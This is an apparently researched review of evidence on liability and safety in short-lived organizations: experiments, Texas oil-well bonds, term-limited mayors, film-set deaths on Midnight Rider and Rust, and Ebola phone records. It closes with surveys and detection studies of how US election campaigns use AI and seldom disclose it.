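*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany, in which the possible victim was a bystander. The students first did five minutes of arithmetic to earn their starting money, so that they would think of it as their own. Each then held 40 units and, in each of five periods, faced a 5% chance of causing an accident, which they could cut to 1% by paying 1 unit. An accident wiped out everything another student in the room had, which was 30 units in some sessions and 50 in others. The whole sequence then ran a second time.

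On average, students paid for the precaution 50% of the time with no liability, 66% under strict liability, and 70% under negligence, where taking the precaution counted as proper care. The last two figures were not significantly different. If all the students had been selfish, either rule would have raised the rate from 0% to 100%, so the law had an effect, but a much smaller one than theory predicts.

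The most relevant comparison for a company with few assets is between the sessions with small and large harm, because a student with at most 40 units could not fully compensate someone who had lost 50. Being unable to pay in full made no significant difference to how often students took the precaution. Under strict liability, they took it 68% of the time when they could pay in full and 64% when they could not. Under negligence, the figures were 69% and 72%.

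Even selfish students had a financial reason to take the precaution, so this result does not show that the judgment-proof problem is harmless. The precaution lowered the risk by four percentage points. Under strict liability, an accident cost the student who caused it 30 units when the harm was small and at least 35 when it was large, so the precaution saved at least 1.2 units in expectation and cost 1. A selfish student would have gained by skipping it only with less than 25 units, or less than 20 under negligence, and no student had so little. Angelova and colleagues therefore did not test anyone in the position of the company in the previous section, whose 500,000 dollars was far below its own threshold of 3.3 million. Jacob, Lambert and Garcia (2022), in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, found that insolvency led to too little investment in safety when two firms jointly caused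 the harm. A film set or building site, where several companies with few assets work side by side, may be closer to that case.

The experiment is more informative about conscience. With no legal reason to take care, students still paid for the precaution half the time, and those who didn't were disproportionately students who rated themselves as selfish. Liability raised the average mainly by changing the behavior of the selfish students. Many campaign volunteers would presumably take care without any threat if they knew what care required. But the students knew the exact odds of an accident and the exact price of preventing it, which someone who has just rented an AI caller seldom knows.

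Evidence on whether care itself declines near a known end is limited and mixed. Angelova and colleagues saw no such trend within their five-period sequences. They report that an earlier 35-period experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter found volatile behavior under strict liability, with subjects taking too much care at first and too little in the final periods. No real person lost money when an accident happened in that earlier experiment, which may have made it easier for subjects to take less care.

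### Small firms in dangerous industries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that businesses use separate small firms to escape liability for harms that take years to appear, such as diseases from exposure at work. A large company that expects such claims has a reason to hand the dangerous stage of production to a small firm, which may have closed by the time its workers fall ill. They analyzed the entry of small firms into US industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability law was changing fast, and found that greater exposure to liability tended to bring more small firms into hazardous industries.

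The finding fits the theory, but it has another possible explanation. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton 1998) shows that stricter liability can attract small firms even when every firm can pay all its debts and none is trying to evade liability. If firms must pay for the harm they cause, and that harm rises steeply with output, the size at which they produce most cheaply falls, and the industry may have room for more firms. In Hamilton's example, a firm's damage is a fixed amount b plus β times the square of its output, and the cheapest size is the square root of b/β. If β quadruples, that size halves. The new entrants in this model take the right amount of care.

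Hamilton's objection shows that researchers cannot learn why small companies exist by counting them. But Hamilton offered a model and no new data, so Ringleb and Wiggins may still be right about what happened. The same caution applies to the tanker figures in the previous section, and even more to film companies, which producers have other reasons to set up. To learn whether thinly financed companies are careless, researchers need to observe the harm they do, preferably before and after something makes them pay for it.

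### Texas makes oil producers carry bonds

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) provides data on firms with little future to lose. An oil or gas well that has stopped producing needs to be plugged, which costs money and earns none. A small producer can go out of business without plugging its well, leaving an "orphan" with no owner to pay for the work. Leaks and blowouts can also cost more than such a company owns. In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring all producers to arrange bonds or insurance that could cover these costs. Previously, only some producers had to do so.

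From March 2002, the law required each producer to show a bond when it renewed its annual operating license, so some had to comply at once and others as late as February 2003. The state regulator assigned the renewal months, and producers could not change them. Boomhower could therefore compare companies that already had bonds with similar companies that did not yet need them, in the same month and at the same oil price. For outcomes this comparison could not capture, Boomhower compared the years before and after the change, and used Louisiana, which had no such reform, as a check. The table combines the main estimates with those in the online appendix to Boomhower's paper.

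| Outcome | Estimated effect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry | Up 5.3 to 6.6 percentage points in the year of the change | Renewals before and after March 2002 |
| Orphan wells per lease, left by departing small producers | Down from about 0.09 to 0.03 | Departures in the three years before and after March 2003 |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down about 23% | Five years before and after June 2001 |
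| Well blowouts per active drilling rig | Down about 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana | Five years before and after June 2001 |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down about 5% | Producers with bonds and those not yet required to have them |

The effects were concentrated among the companies with least to lose. Of the smallest fifth of producers, 28.3% left the industry in the year the requirement took effect, compared with 16.5% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth hardly changed, at 7.1% and 7.0%. Departing companies together left about 16 orphan wells a month before the change and about 3 afterwards. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations by large drillers did not change meaningfully, while those by small drillers fell noticeably.

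Much of the oil production continued under different owners. The smallest 60% of producers gave up 15.6% of their leases that year, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years, and the increase was larger for their most productive leases. Most of the production went to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

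The evidence is strongest on output, because the assigned renewal months come close to a random experiment. In other years, renewing a license had no measurable effect on small producers' output, so the paperwork itself is unlikely to have caused the change. The evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker because it compares periods before and after the law passed, and other changes could have contributed. The law also passed months before anyone had to show a bond. Boomhower reviewed every other rule the regulator adopted or amended in 2001 and 2002 and found them mainly procedural. Adding Louisiana to the analysis reduced the estimated fall in blowouts but left it large.

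This is good evidence that companies which cannot pay for harm take too little care, and that financial security arranged in advance can change this. It is the closest real-world test of the judgment-proof problem described here, and it involves actual damage by companies, some of which were about to disappear. Applying it to a film company or a campaign takes more caution, partly because the improvement came about through insurers' pricing. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a driller's ability to cover environmental costs and its safety record. Companies with bad records had to improve, pay more or leave, and those with the worst records left. A newly formed film company would have no record, so an insurer would have to examine the producer behind it.

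Texas producers also had nine to twenty months after the law passed to find a bond, which is longer than many campaigns last. Insurers can estimate the cost of plugging a well from its depth and condition, but few could estimate what an AI caller's mistakes are likely to cost a committee. Some of the producers who left may have been careful, since the price of a bond has to cover the insurer's expenses as well as the expected damage.

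Single-purpose companies are a particular concern when several have the same owner. Of the 10,489 oil and gas operators in the Texas data, 1,175 had a recorded link to at least one other. When Boomhower treated each linked group as one firm, the results barely changed. That suggests the main findings do not depend on owners who split one business into several, but it also means the findings offer little evidence about how such owners behave.

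The requirement did not end the problem. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Texas still had nearly 8,900 wells with no established owner, and that at least eight had burst with brine since October 2024. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied how large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller ones with little capital. The University of Michigan's Ford School, describing their research, puts the cost of plugging a typical well at 22,000 to 180,000 dollars and notes that the financial assurances states require are often too low to make companies plug their wells. Ringleb and Wiggins suspected much the same pattern decades earlier, and in the oil and gas industry researchers can follow individual wells from one owner to the next.

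### Mayors who cannot run again

The Texas results cannot isolate the effect of a short future, because a bond also changes how much money a company can lose. Term limits isolate it better, because they take away an official's next election without making the official poorer. Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, and federal auditors have examined how towns chosen by lottery spent federal money. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used the audit reports to compare first-term mayors, who could run again, with second-term mayors, who could not, and found that the first-term mayors misappropriated 27% less.

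Second-term mayors have also had more time to learn how to steal, which could explain the gap. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who later won re-election and so were presumably of similar ability. The difference remained, and it was larger where courts were less likely to punish corruption. This fits the idea that the prospect of future office matters most when the law is weak, as it often is for someone harmed by an organization that has dissolved.

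The 27% probably understates the effect of having no future. Mayors who had reached the term limit could still seek another office or return after sitting out a term, and most had a reputation to keep in the town where they would go on living. The prospect of another election may do less to prevent harm from a campaign's AI caller, because most of that danger comes from haste and inattention, whereas stealing public money is deliberate. A candidate who plans to run again is in roughly the position of a first-term mayor, but the manager who sets up the caller may be working for that candidate only once.

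## Field studies and accident investigations of film crews, building projects and disaster responses

Field studies and accident investigations can show how strangers divide up a dangerous job on their first day together, while experiments and statistics show only how people respond to incentives. Researchers have observed such crews on film sets, at fires and on an industrial site, and they mostly describe people taking care without a lasting organization to make them do it. Safety regulators have also reconstructed two film shoots on which somebody died, and reported that the managers knew the usual precautions but dropped them.

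### Trusting people for their jobs

In *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, Meyerson, Weick and Kramer (1996) used the idea of swift trust to explain how people who have never met can depend on one another at once. Trust usually grows as people see one another keep promises, but a temporary group has no time for that. Its members rely on whatever information they have, often little more than a job title. A camera operator who has just met an electrician assumes that the electrician can wire a lamp safely, because people who can't seldom get the job. *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* treats swift trust as different in kind from trust based on experience of someone, because people form it before they have dealt with each other.

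Swift trust is warranted only when people can do the work their roles imply. If productions start hiring electricians who cannot wire lamps, the camera operator will still trust them, with no shared history to prompt doubt. Meyerson and colleagues expected trust to form faster among people from a small pool of workers, where news of bad work spreads, and more slowly where roles are unclear.

Bechky (2006), in *Gaffers, Gofers, and Grips*, found that film crews coordinate their work largely through roles. (A gaffer is the chief lighting electrician, a grip rigs and supports equipment, and a gofer runs errands.) These roles carry over from one film to the next even though the company is new, so a grip who joins a production already knows roughly what the job includes and whom to ask. Bechky therefore thinks researchers are wrong to portray temporary organizations as ephemeral and unstable,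 as they often do. Crew members settle the details of their roles on set by thanking people warmly for doing their part, correcting them politely and joking about who is supposed to do what. They have a practical reason to accept correction, because the people around them may recommend them for their next job.

This supports the idea that concern for their careers can discipline people whose employer is about to disappear. But it complicates the economists' version, in which careless workers get a bad reputation. On a film set, people seem to earn a good reputation by filling their role as others expect. An electrician is expected to wire lamps safely, but a hairdresser who thinks the location is dangerous may be expected to keep quiet.

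### Roles that people practice before the emergency

Emergency services in the United States have a more formal arrangement called the Incident Command System, a standard set of roles that responders fill as an emergency grows. It begins with an incident commander, who can add chiefs for operations, planning, logistics and finance. Another standard role is the safety officer, who looks for hazards to responders and has the authority to stop an unsafe act on the spot.

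Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied a large Californian fire department that used the system, and found it much more flexible than its organization chart suggests. Firefighters built up the structure as more of them arrived, moved between roles, and let whoever knew most about a problem make the decisions, whatever their rank. When an approach was failing, they could withdraw and reorganize. They could improvise safely because they shared training and rules and their officers worked to maintain a shared understanding of the fire.

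The organization formed to fight a fire is temporary, but the permanent department behind it trains people between fires and can answer questions afterwards. A coalition of charities and volunteers formed after a flood may have no permanent organization behind it. Roles can also take shape during the work, and Zolin and Gibbons (2014) argue in *How Emergent Roles and Structures Create Trust in Hastily Formed Interorganizational Teams* that these roles can create trust too. But if the role of safety officer emerges only on the third day, the team has no safety officer for the first two.

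Few researchers have measured what such structures achieve. Valentine and Edmondson (2015) did so in *How Mesolevel Structures Enable Role-Based Coordination*, a study of a hospital emergency department that grouped whoever was on shift into small teams, each with a fixed set of roles. The time patients spent in the department improved by 40%. That is an impressive gain in speed for people who might never have worked together before, but such a structure does not necessarily make them more careful.

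### Renovating a gas-storage site

Mazzorana-Kremer and Martin (2021), in *La sécurité industrielle défiée par les organisations temporaires*, studied safety at a gas storage site in the higher of the two danger classes in European law on major industrial accidents. Contractors were building new compression equipment there while the regular staff kept the old machines running. The staff and contractors formed a temporary organization for as long as both systems existed side by side. The study lasted seven months and included 26 interviews and three rounds of observation.

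The contractors were working to a deadline that the site's staff did not have. Managers met daily to set priorities, and the project's representatives pressed for their jobs to go ahead of preventive maintenance on the old machines. One manager admitted that the site had cancelled some planned maintenance to keep to the schedule, though never maintenance that regulations required. Contractors also needed a work permit from the site's operators for every job. On some mornings more than thirty people were waiting outside for permits, and a crew that arrived at half past seven might not start work until ten. Some contractors looked for ways to work without a permit.

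The two groups also understood safety differently. The site's staff worried about a major gas accident and had learned much of their craft by word of mouth. The contractors knew their equipment very well but knew little about gas, and they thought of safety mainly as avoiding injuries at work. Several had not heard of certain safety operations that the site needed and had left them out of their designs.

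Three changes helped. The site already had a list of the equipment most important for preventing a major accident, and managers came to treat checks on that equipment as fixed when they rescheduled other tasks. They set up regular joint meetings and training. They also appointed two full-time "interface" managers to settle disputes between the project and the site. The original plan included these posts, but somebody cut them before the work began. The interface managers often made contractors lower their targets and leave time for safety work. They also persuaded the site's staff not to stop everything over minor defects. Mazzorana-Kremer and Martin think they could do this because they had no other job, and so no stake in either side's success.

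Ranking the checks got staff used to postponing or cancelling lower-ranked tasks that also concerned safety. The study covers a single site where no major accident happened, so it can't show that any of these changes prevented one. Conditions there were also favorable, because a permanent operator was present, owned the land and could refuse a permit. Most film companies work without such an operator.

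### Filming on a railway bridge

Two film-makers formed Film Allman LLC in 2013 to make one film, *Midnight Rider*, about the musician Gregg Allman. On February 20, 2014, the first day of shooting, the crew put a hospital bed across the tracks of a railway bridge in Georgia to film a dream sequence that would last thirty seconds at most. A freight train killed Sarah Jones, a 27-year-old camera assistant. According to OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, eight other workers were injured as they tried to escape.

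The fullest account is *Secretary of Labor v. Film Allman, LLC*, a 2015 decision by a judge of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent body that hears appeals against OSHA's penalties. In January the railway company, CSX, turned down a request to film a motorcycle scene on its tracks, and the film-makers rewrote the scene. In February the location manager asked about the bridge scene in an email he wrote with the unit production manager, who was in charge of money and hiring. They gave the number of people who would need to be on the tracks as five because the production manager thought a larger number would lead to a refusal. They also placed the scene just south of the bridge. CSX refused again at 10:47 on the morning of the shoot. The crew set off at about half past one, and more than twenty people were on the bridge when the train came.

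By then the managers had dropped nearly every customary precaution. Film crews normally hold a "tech scout", a visit by the director and heads of department to each location to look for problems. This crew did not visit the bridge, which was an hour and a half away. Taking about thirty paid people there would have been expensive, and the director testified that "it was probably a financial reason we didn't go there". An assistant asked whether to attach the industry's bulletin on railway safety to the call sheet, the crew's daily notice of where to be and what to expect. The production manager said no because he disliked thick call sheets. Nobody held a safety meeting, and there was no medic.

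The crew heard that only two trains were due and that they would have sixty seconds to get clear if another came. The judge could not establish where either figure had come from. About 35 trains a day used the line, and video from the set suggests that people had about forty seconds to get clear.

The accident happened on the first day of a shoot that was to last about five weeks, so it doesn't look like an end-game effect. The crew was under time pressure because the lead actor was available for only one week of filming and the director wanted the light between four and six in the afternoon.

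The case also doesn't fit easily with the idea that people take too little care because they have too little to lose. The director and the first assistant director, who was responsible for safety, were on the bridge too. Film Allman argued that they would not have gone there if they had known it was dangerous. The judge rejected this and found that they had cared no more about their own safety than about the crew's. On either view, they were already risking their lives, and a larger fine or bond would have given them little more reason to take care. An insurer might have stopped the shoot by demanding to see the railway's written permission, but that would have been a check on the facts rather than an incentive.

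### What reputation did on the bridge

In unusually direct testimony about career concerns, the location manager said he did not go to the bridge that day because he had "a reputation to uphold." The judge had some doubts about this explanation because the manager had texted a contact the evening before, when CSX had not yet replied, to say that he was too busy to come. If his explanation is true, concern for his reputation kept him away from the shoot but did not lead him to warn anyone. He testified that he trusted the other managers to keep people safe, much as the theory of swift trust would predict.

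Lower-ranking crew members had a reason to keep quiet. A hairstylist whose arm was broken by the train had been on the job for two days. She felt unsafe on the bridge but was afraid of losing work or seeming a troublemaker, and the production manager agreed that a crew member would not want that kind of reputation. The lead actor did ask how long they would have to get off the bridge, and the judge noted that he did not face the same economic pressure. A lighting technician asked about six times what the plan was, got no answer and walked off the bridge.

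News of both carelessness and complaints spreads in a small labor market, and news of complaints may well spread faster. Future employers can easily learn that someone held up a shoot, but unless there is an accident, they will rarely learn that someone noticed a danger and said nothing.

Representatives of the crew's union shut down the production the day after the accident, and it never resumed. Film Allman argued that it had no employees left to punish, so the names of people who had spoken to OSHA no longer needed protection. The judge disagreed because former employees still need references and a new employer might hold their cooperation with OSHA against them.

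The judge upheld penalties of $74,900, about 1.5% of the film's budget of roughly $5 million. Of this, $70,000 was the legal maximum for a willful violation, one that an employer commits knowingly or with plain indifference to safety. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit left the finding and the penalty in place in *Film Allman, LLC v. Secretary of Labor* (2017). The people behind the company also faced criminal charges. The director pleaded guilty to criminal trespass and involuntary manslaughter and went to jail. The production manager accepted conviction on the same charges without admitting guilt, and a court convicted the first assistant director.

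### Live ammunition on the set of *Rust*

On October 21, 2021, during a rehearsal for the western *Rust* in New Mexico, a revolver that the actor Alec Baldwin was holding fired a live round. It killed the cinematographer, Halyna Hutchins, and injured the director, Joel Souza. The state's safety regulator held the employer, Rust Movie Productions LLC, responsible.

The film industry had long had guidelines for this hazard. Its Safety Bulletin #1, published by a joint committee of employers and unions, prohibits bringing live ammunition onto a set. It makes the property master, or a weapons handler in the property master's absence, responsible for every firearm. That person has nineteen listed duties, including loading the guns, checking them before each use and accounting for all of them before anyone leaves. The bulletin also tells the production company to leave time in its schedule for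 that last count.

The film *Rust* had an armorer, a specialist in charge of guns and ammunition. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Rust Movie Productions issued 'Willful' citation for Halyna Hutchins' avoidable death* (2022) includes the state's investigation, which drew on 14 interviews and 566 documents. The table lists the events described in the investigation in order. The line producer hired crew and approved their hours.

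| October 2021 | Events in the state's account |
|---|---|
| 10th | The line producer tells the armorer that her contract allows eight paid days for work on guns. She is to spend the rest of her time as a props assistant. |
| 14th | The line producer complains that the armorer is neglecting props, and that colleagues have twice seen an unattended shotgun. The armorer answers that guns have to come first. |
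| 16th | Two guns fire blanks by accident. A camera assistant texts the unit production manager that the set is "super unsafe". Managers do not investigate. |
| 17th | The armorer says that she has reached her eighth day. The line producer rules out further training days. |
| 20th | The camera assistant resigns, citing safety among other complaints. |
| 21st | The first assistant director, who is also the safety coordinator, hands over the revolver in the belief that it holds only dummy rounds. |

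The state concluded that the company showed "plain indifference" to a danger it recognized. In particular, managers did not give the armorer enough time to check the ammunition for live rounds. A producer told investigators that everyone on the set could stop work, but this does not seem to have helped. The safety coordinator was present when both guns went off by accident and, according to the state, took no action.

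Rust Movie Productions' *Notice of Contest* (2022) disputes most of this. The company said it had dealt properly with the accidental discharges and briefed the crew, and that there was a safety meeting on the morning of the shooting. It said the armorer had plenty of time for her work with guns, which always took priority, and that the camera assistant had no expertise in safety and had left because of his hotel. It also denied being the employer responsible for supervising the set, and argued that the law lets producers, whose expertise is in finance and logistics, delegate firearm safety to experts.

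The two sides settled, so no tribunal decided between these accounts, and the evidence about *Rust* is weaker than the evidence about *Midnight Rider*, where a judge heard witnesses for four days and an appeal court reviewed the result. But the emails and text messages about the armorer's days exist, whichever side is right about what they meant.

### Collecting a fine from a one-film company

The state addressed its *Citation and Notification of Penalty* (2022) to Rust Movie Productions "and its successors" and set the penalty at $136,793, the most that state law allowed. The wording may help if another business takes over a film company's work, but not if the company finishes the film, distributes the money and closes, because then there is no successor.

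The company appealed in May 2022, and an informal review failed to settle the matter. In February 2023 the parties agreed to reduce the penalty to $100,000 and the classification from "willful-serious" to "serious", according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *OHSB Investigation of Rust Production Company*. The *Settlement Agreement* (2023) states that neither side admits anything. The reduced penalty was still the state's largest for workplace safety since 2010, according to the department's announcement, *OHSB reaches settlement with Rust Movie Productions, LLC* (2023). The agreement became final in March, seventeen months after the shooting. Claims Journal's *Workplace-Safety Sanction Finalized in Alec Baldwin Shooting* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the company had paid.

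Under the settlement, for five years Rust Movie Productions must give the state thirty days' notice before it starts any production work in New Mexico, and the state may then inspect the set. This would constrain a permanent studio, but a company formed for one film may never make another, and the settlement might not bind its producers if they return with a new company.

The regulator had some leverage while the film was unfinished. The citation required the company to correct the violations before it resumed work, and in *'Rust' production reaches settlement with New Mexico Health and Safety Bureau* (2023), the company's lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that the company's top priority had always been to complete the film. By contrast, Film Allman, whose production had ended, fought its penalty for more than two years. This suggests that a regulator can get more from a short-lived organization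 while it still has something to finish.

### Phone records in the Ebola epidemic

Trains and guns are obvious dangers, and deaths are investigated, but disaster responders can also cause harm that nobody sees. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, aid organizations and researchers pressed mobile-phone companies for access to call records, which list who phoned whom, when, and through which mast. They hoped to track people's movements and predict where the disease would spread.

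Sean McDonald's *Ebola: A Big Data Disaster* (2016) examined the effort to use mobile phone records in the Ebola response, with Liberia as the main case. McDonald argued that handing over the records without people's consent or a proper legal process could break the law, and that removing names would not reliably hide whose records they were. The benefit was also doubtful, because Ebola spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is ill, while a phone mast shows only roughly where a person is. McDonald regarded the project as an experiment on people who were in no position to refuse, conducted under cover of an emergency.

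The case against the responders is less clear than in the two films. McDonald identified legal and practical risks but did not list people whom the records had harmed. Thousands of people were dying, so it was reasonable to look for anything that might slow the epidemic. But the same urgency made it hard to ask whether the data would help. Emergency teams had experts on infection, and a safety officer knows to look for an unstable wall, but it is less clear whose job it was to object to a database. A copy of the records could also outlast the coalition that had asked for them, and the people whose calls it listed would not know whom to ask about it.

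### Reading the two kinds of evidence together

Regulators wrote about *Midnight Rider* and *Rust* because people died. Such reports can show how an accident came about, but not how often short-lived organizations are careless or whether permanent ones do better. Suppose that a thousand productions use guns, a hundred of them cut the armorer's hours, and one of those hundred has a fatal accident. The investigators will find the cut in hours and may well be right that it mattered, but they will not hear about the 99 that made the same cut without a fatal accident. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a warning look clearer than it did at the time.

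Field studies have the opposite weakness. Fatal accidents are rare, so a researcher who spends weeks on film sets will probably see none and may mistake a crew's good order for safety. Managers also have to let the researcher in. Mazzorana-Kremer and Martin negotiated access in advance, on the understanding that they were not there to look for people's errors. A company that was skipping safety precautions would be less likely to agree.

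The two bodies of evidence overlap more than this suggests. The *Midnight Rider* hearing recorded what crews normally do, because the judge needed a standard for comparison. Witnesses described safety meetings, scouting trips and bulletins as routine. The same location manager had once arranged for another film to shoot on CSX's tracks, with about six of the railway's staff present and a compulsory safety meeting, which he called "quite expensive". The *Midnight Rider* production did not follow this custom, which would have taken time and money. At the gas-storage site, where nothing went badly wrong, people under a deadline also tried to get around permits.

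The cases differed in how easily someone outside the project could stop the work. The gas site's operators were standing at the door. CSX refused by email and had nobody at the bridge to enforce its refusal. The neighboring landowner had agreed to the visit, and its guards unlocked the gate. Whether a gatekeeper can reliably prevent misconduct, as Kraakman requires, therefore depends partly on physical access. A software vendor can suspend an account at once, so it is closer to the position of the gas site's operators than to that of CSX, provided it knows there is something to stop.

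The cases also differ in whether the person responsible for safety had a schedule to keep. The first assistant director on *Midnight Rider* drew up the shooting schedule and supervised safety, and the one on *Rust* managed the set and was the safety coordinator. Anyone in that position who stops the work delays their own schedule. The gas site's interface managers had no schedule of their own to protect, and the Incident Command System makes safety a separate post in a large emergency. Four cases can't establish that separating the jobs prevents accidents, particularly as most film crews combine them and work safely. But the separation would explain why the same kind of role worked in some places and failed in others, which differences in individual character would not.

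### A tool that belongs to no craft

Everyone on a film set knows that the property master and the armorer are responsible for guns, so a worried actor knows whom to ask. According to the state, this arrangement failed on *Rust* because managers gave the armorer too little time and authority, but she could at least put her objections in writing. Projects often adopt an AI system without giving anyone a similar responsibility for it. The sound department, the editor or the production office might introduce a tool that imitates voices, and each may assume that another has looked into its risks.

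Swift trust could make this worse if people extend it from a sound recordist to the tool, because the job title doesn't show that the recordist knows where the tool sends an actor's voice or what the vendor may do with it. Meyerson and colleagues' point about blurred roles would suggest that people grow more cautious when nobody is clearly responsible for a task, but this may not happen with AI, because a tool that is easy to use gives them little reason to notice that nobody is responsible.

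The lack of a craft also affects what regulators can prove. Neither film company had broken a detailed government rule about trains or guns on film sets. Both regulators relied mainly on a general duty to protect workers from "recognized" hazards, and the industry's safety bulletins were good evidence that film-makers recognized these ones. The New Mexico citation pointed to Safety Bulletin #1 by name. An employer whose AI tool harms a worker in some new way could more plausibly say that nobody in the industry had known of the danger. (The duty in these cases protects employees in any event, so it would not help a voter who received a wrong closing time.)

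Delegation is also harder to defend with a new AI product. Rust Movie Productions argued that producers may leave firearms to experts. A production can hire a firearms expert, but the people who best understand a new AI product may all work for the vendor, and they may never learn what the production is using it for.

A general safety role adapts to new tools better than a specialist craft does, because it covers any hazard that arises. The Incident Command System's safety officer can stop the use of a machine without waiting for a bulletin about it. A campaign or film company could give someone similar authority over AI. But that person may find hazards harder to spot than a safety officer at a fire, who has years of experience of how buildings burn and can often see that a roof is about to fall. If an AI caller's instructions include an old leaflet with the wrong poll closing time, it will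 look much like a current one, and the person overseeing the calls would have to know the correct time and think to check.

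## How election campaigns use AI and whether they disclose it

Candidates publish much of what they produce, so researchers can look for AI in their websites, posts and advertisements without asking permission. Most of this research comes from the United States. AI use by campaigns there grew quickly between 2023 and 2026, and few told voters about it. It is harder to establish whether campaigns behave this way because they are about to end.

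### What campaign professionals do with AI

Political consultants move from one campaign to the next. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) and its foundation have surveyed them twice about AI. In spring 2025, 34% of 200 consultants used AI daily and 59% used it at least weekly, according to the AAPC Foundation's *AAPC Member Views on Artificial Intelligence in 2024*. Among the 213 consultants in AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), the figures were 57% and 83%. More than a third of this second group had at least experimented with AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own. But 57% of the group were owners or partners, so the 2026 survey is more informative about lasting firms than about campaign staff who leave in November.

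Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports on an online survey of 68 campaign professionals, 87% of whom used AI at least several times a week. Seventy-seven percent used it to produce more work, 59% to draft copy and 53% to create ads. A third had no policy on which tools people could use, what data they could enter or who had to approve the results. Katie Harbath, one of the survey's organizers, was not very surprised by this, because campaigns are often put together quickly and shut down even faster. A campaign's short life is a plausible reason for weak oversight, but the reported results do not compare campaigns with permanent firms of the same size.

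*Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) emphasizes that most misuse of generative AI in the 2024 elections did not come from campaigns. Jackson and Harper interviewed 20 consultants, vendors and other people in the field between October and December 2024. Some campaigns experimented with AI publicly. Three presidential candidates offered voters chatbots that imitated them (OpenAI cut off two), and Shamaine Daniels, a candidate in Pennsylvania, used a fully synthetic telephone caller much like the one the imaginary council candidate rented. All these candidates lost, but they got plenty of press coverage.

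Campaigns' own caution may not be the only reason misuse of AI was limited in 2024. The Center for Democracy and Technology concluded from interviews with campaign professionals that AI companies' policies had also helped prevent it, but warned that those norms were breaking down.

### Looking for AI in candidates' own material

For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) listed 12,977 candidates who ran for Congress, governor, state attorney general, state legislature or mayor between 2023 and 2025. They then collected text and images from the candidates' websites, campaign emails and X accounts, so they did not have to rely on campaigns to report their own AI use.

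About 45% of the candidates left nothing the researchers could score. Some may never have had a website or an account, and others had stopped maintaining theirs after the election. The gaps were largest in small races. The researchers found websites for 97% of US House candidates in 2024, but only 40% of state house candidates in 2023. The results therefore describe campaigns that left a public record, and these may differ from the campaigns that disappeared completely.

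For text, the researchers used Pangram, a commercial detector that scores each sample from 0 (no AI assistance) to 1 (fully AI-generated) and labels it "AI", "Human" or "Mixed". They counted "AI" and "Mixed" as detected AI, and found it in 7.6% of 29,996 samples. They did not measure Pangram's error rate on campaign material. Other researchers had found that it seldom mistakes human writing for AI. But it works best on passages of more than 100 words, and just over half the samples were posts on X, which tend to be short.

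The researchers used GPT-5.4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to detect AI-generated images, and it flagged 6.1% of 104,562 images. They had tested it on 340 images that another team had already labelled, half of them AI-generated. The model disagreed with the labels on 21.7% of the test images. It missed about 33% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others.

The detector wrongly flagged about a tenth of ordinary images in testing, which makes the main result hard to interpret. At that rate, it would flag about 10% of a collection with no AI images, yet it flagged only 6.1% of the campaign images. Its false alarm rate must have been lower on campaign images than on the test images, but nobody has measured how much lower. If it made no false alarms and still missed a third of the AI images, the true share of AI images would be about 9%. If most of the flagged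 images were false alarms, the true share could be much lower than 6.1%.

The trend over time is less sensitive to such errors, as long as the detectors make them at a similar rate each year. Gueorguieva and colleagues combined the text and image results into one score per candidate, roughly the share of the candidate's material that the detectors attributed to AI. The average score rose from 0.057 in 2024 to 0.076 in 2025 for state house candidates, and from 0.055 to 0.089 for state senate candidates. Both increases were statistically significant.

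These methods cannot find AI that leaves no trace in public material. Campaign finance reports showed that 129 of the candidates whose material the researchers scored had paid for AI tools. The detectors had found no AI in the material of about half of these 129. The most common purchases were Prompt.io and Calltime AI, and most of the tools on the list are for outreach or logistics. An AI telephone caller adds nothing to a candidate's website, so a campaign could make thousands of calls with one and still receive a score close to zero.

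### How seldom campaigns tell voters

Gueorguieva and colleagues searched all the website text for acknowledgments of AI and found only one, a notice that a site contained "content created with artificial intelligence". They also examined 505 posts on X with images that the detector had flagged. Neither the candidates nor the platform had disclosed AI use in any of them.

Some of those 505 images were probably ordinary photographs, which needed no disclosure. But unless nearly all of them were, campaigns normally don't disclose their use of AI. This is usually legal because most state laws on AI in elections cover only "materially deceptive" content, so a candidate can normally publish an AI-written biography without a label. Candidates who paid someone else to build their site may not know that AI was used.

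In a survey of campaign professionals that Campaigns & Elections reported, only 12% said they always disclosed their use of AI in material voters would see, while 31% said they never did or had not decided. The sample was so small that 12% is about eight people.

The AAPC asked consultants which uses of AI they thought were ethical, but not how often they disclosed AI. In 2026, 91% said it was unethical to invent voter testimonials with AI without disclosing it, and 69% said it was unethical even with disclosure. If the campaign disclosed it, 48% considered it ethical to use realistic AI audio of a candidate reading a quotation that had only appeared in print. Without disclosure, 14% did. Consultants evidently think disclosure matters for fabricated people and voices. They may see no need for it when a chatbot lightly edits a fundraising email, which could explain some of the gap between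 their principles and the 12%.

Campaigns also have a selfish reason not to disclose their use of AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment by Matthew Dempsey (2026), in which voters who saw a disclosure of AI in campaign material rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy. Harbath suspects that campaigns avoid disclosure for this reason. If so, a disclosure rule puts the campaigns that obey it at a disadvantage, unless voters or regulators can catch those that don't.

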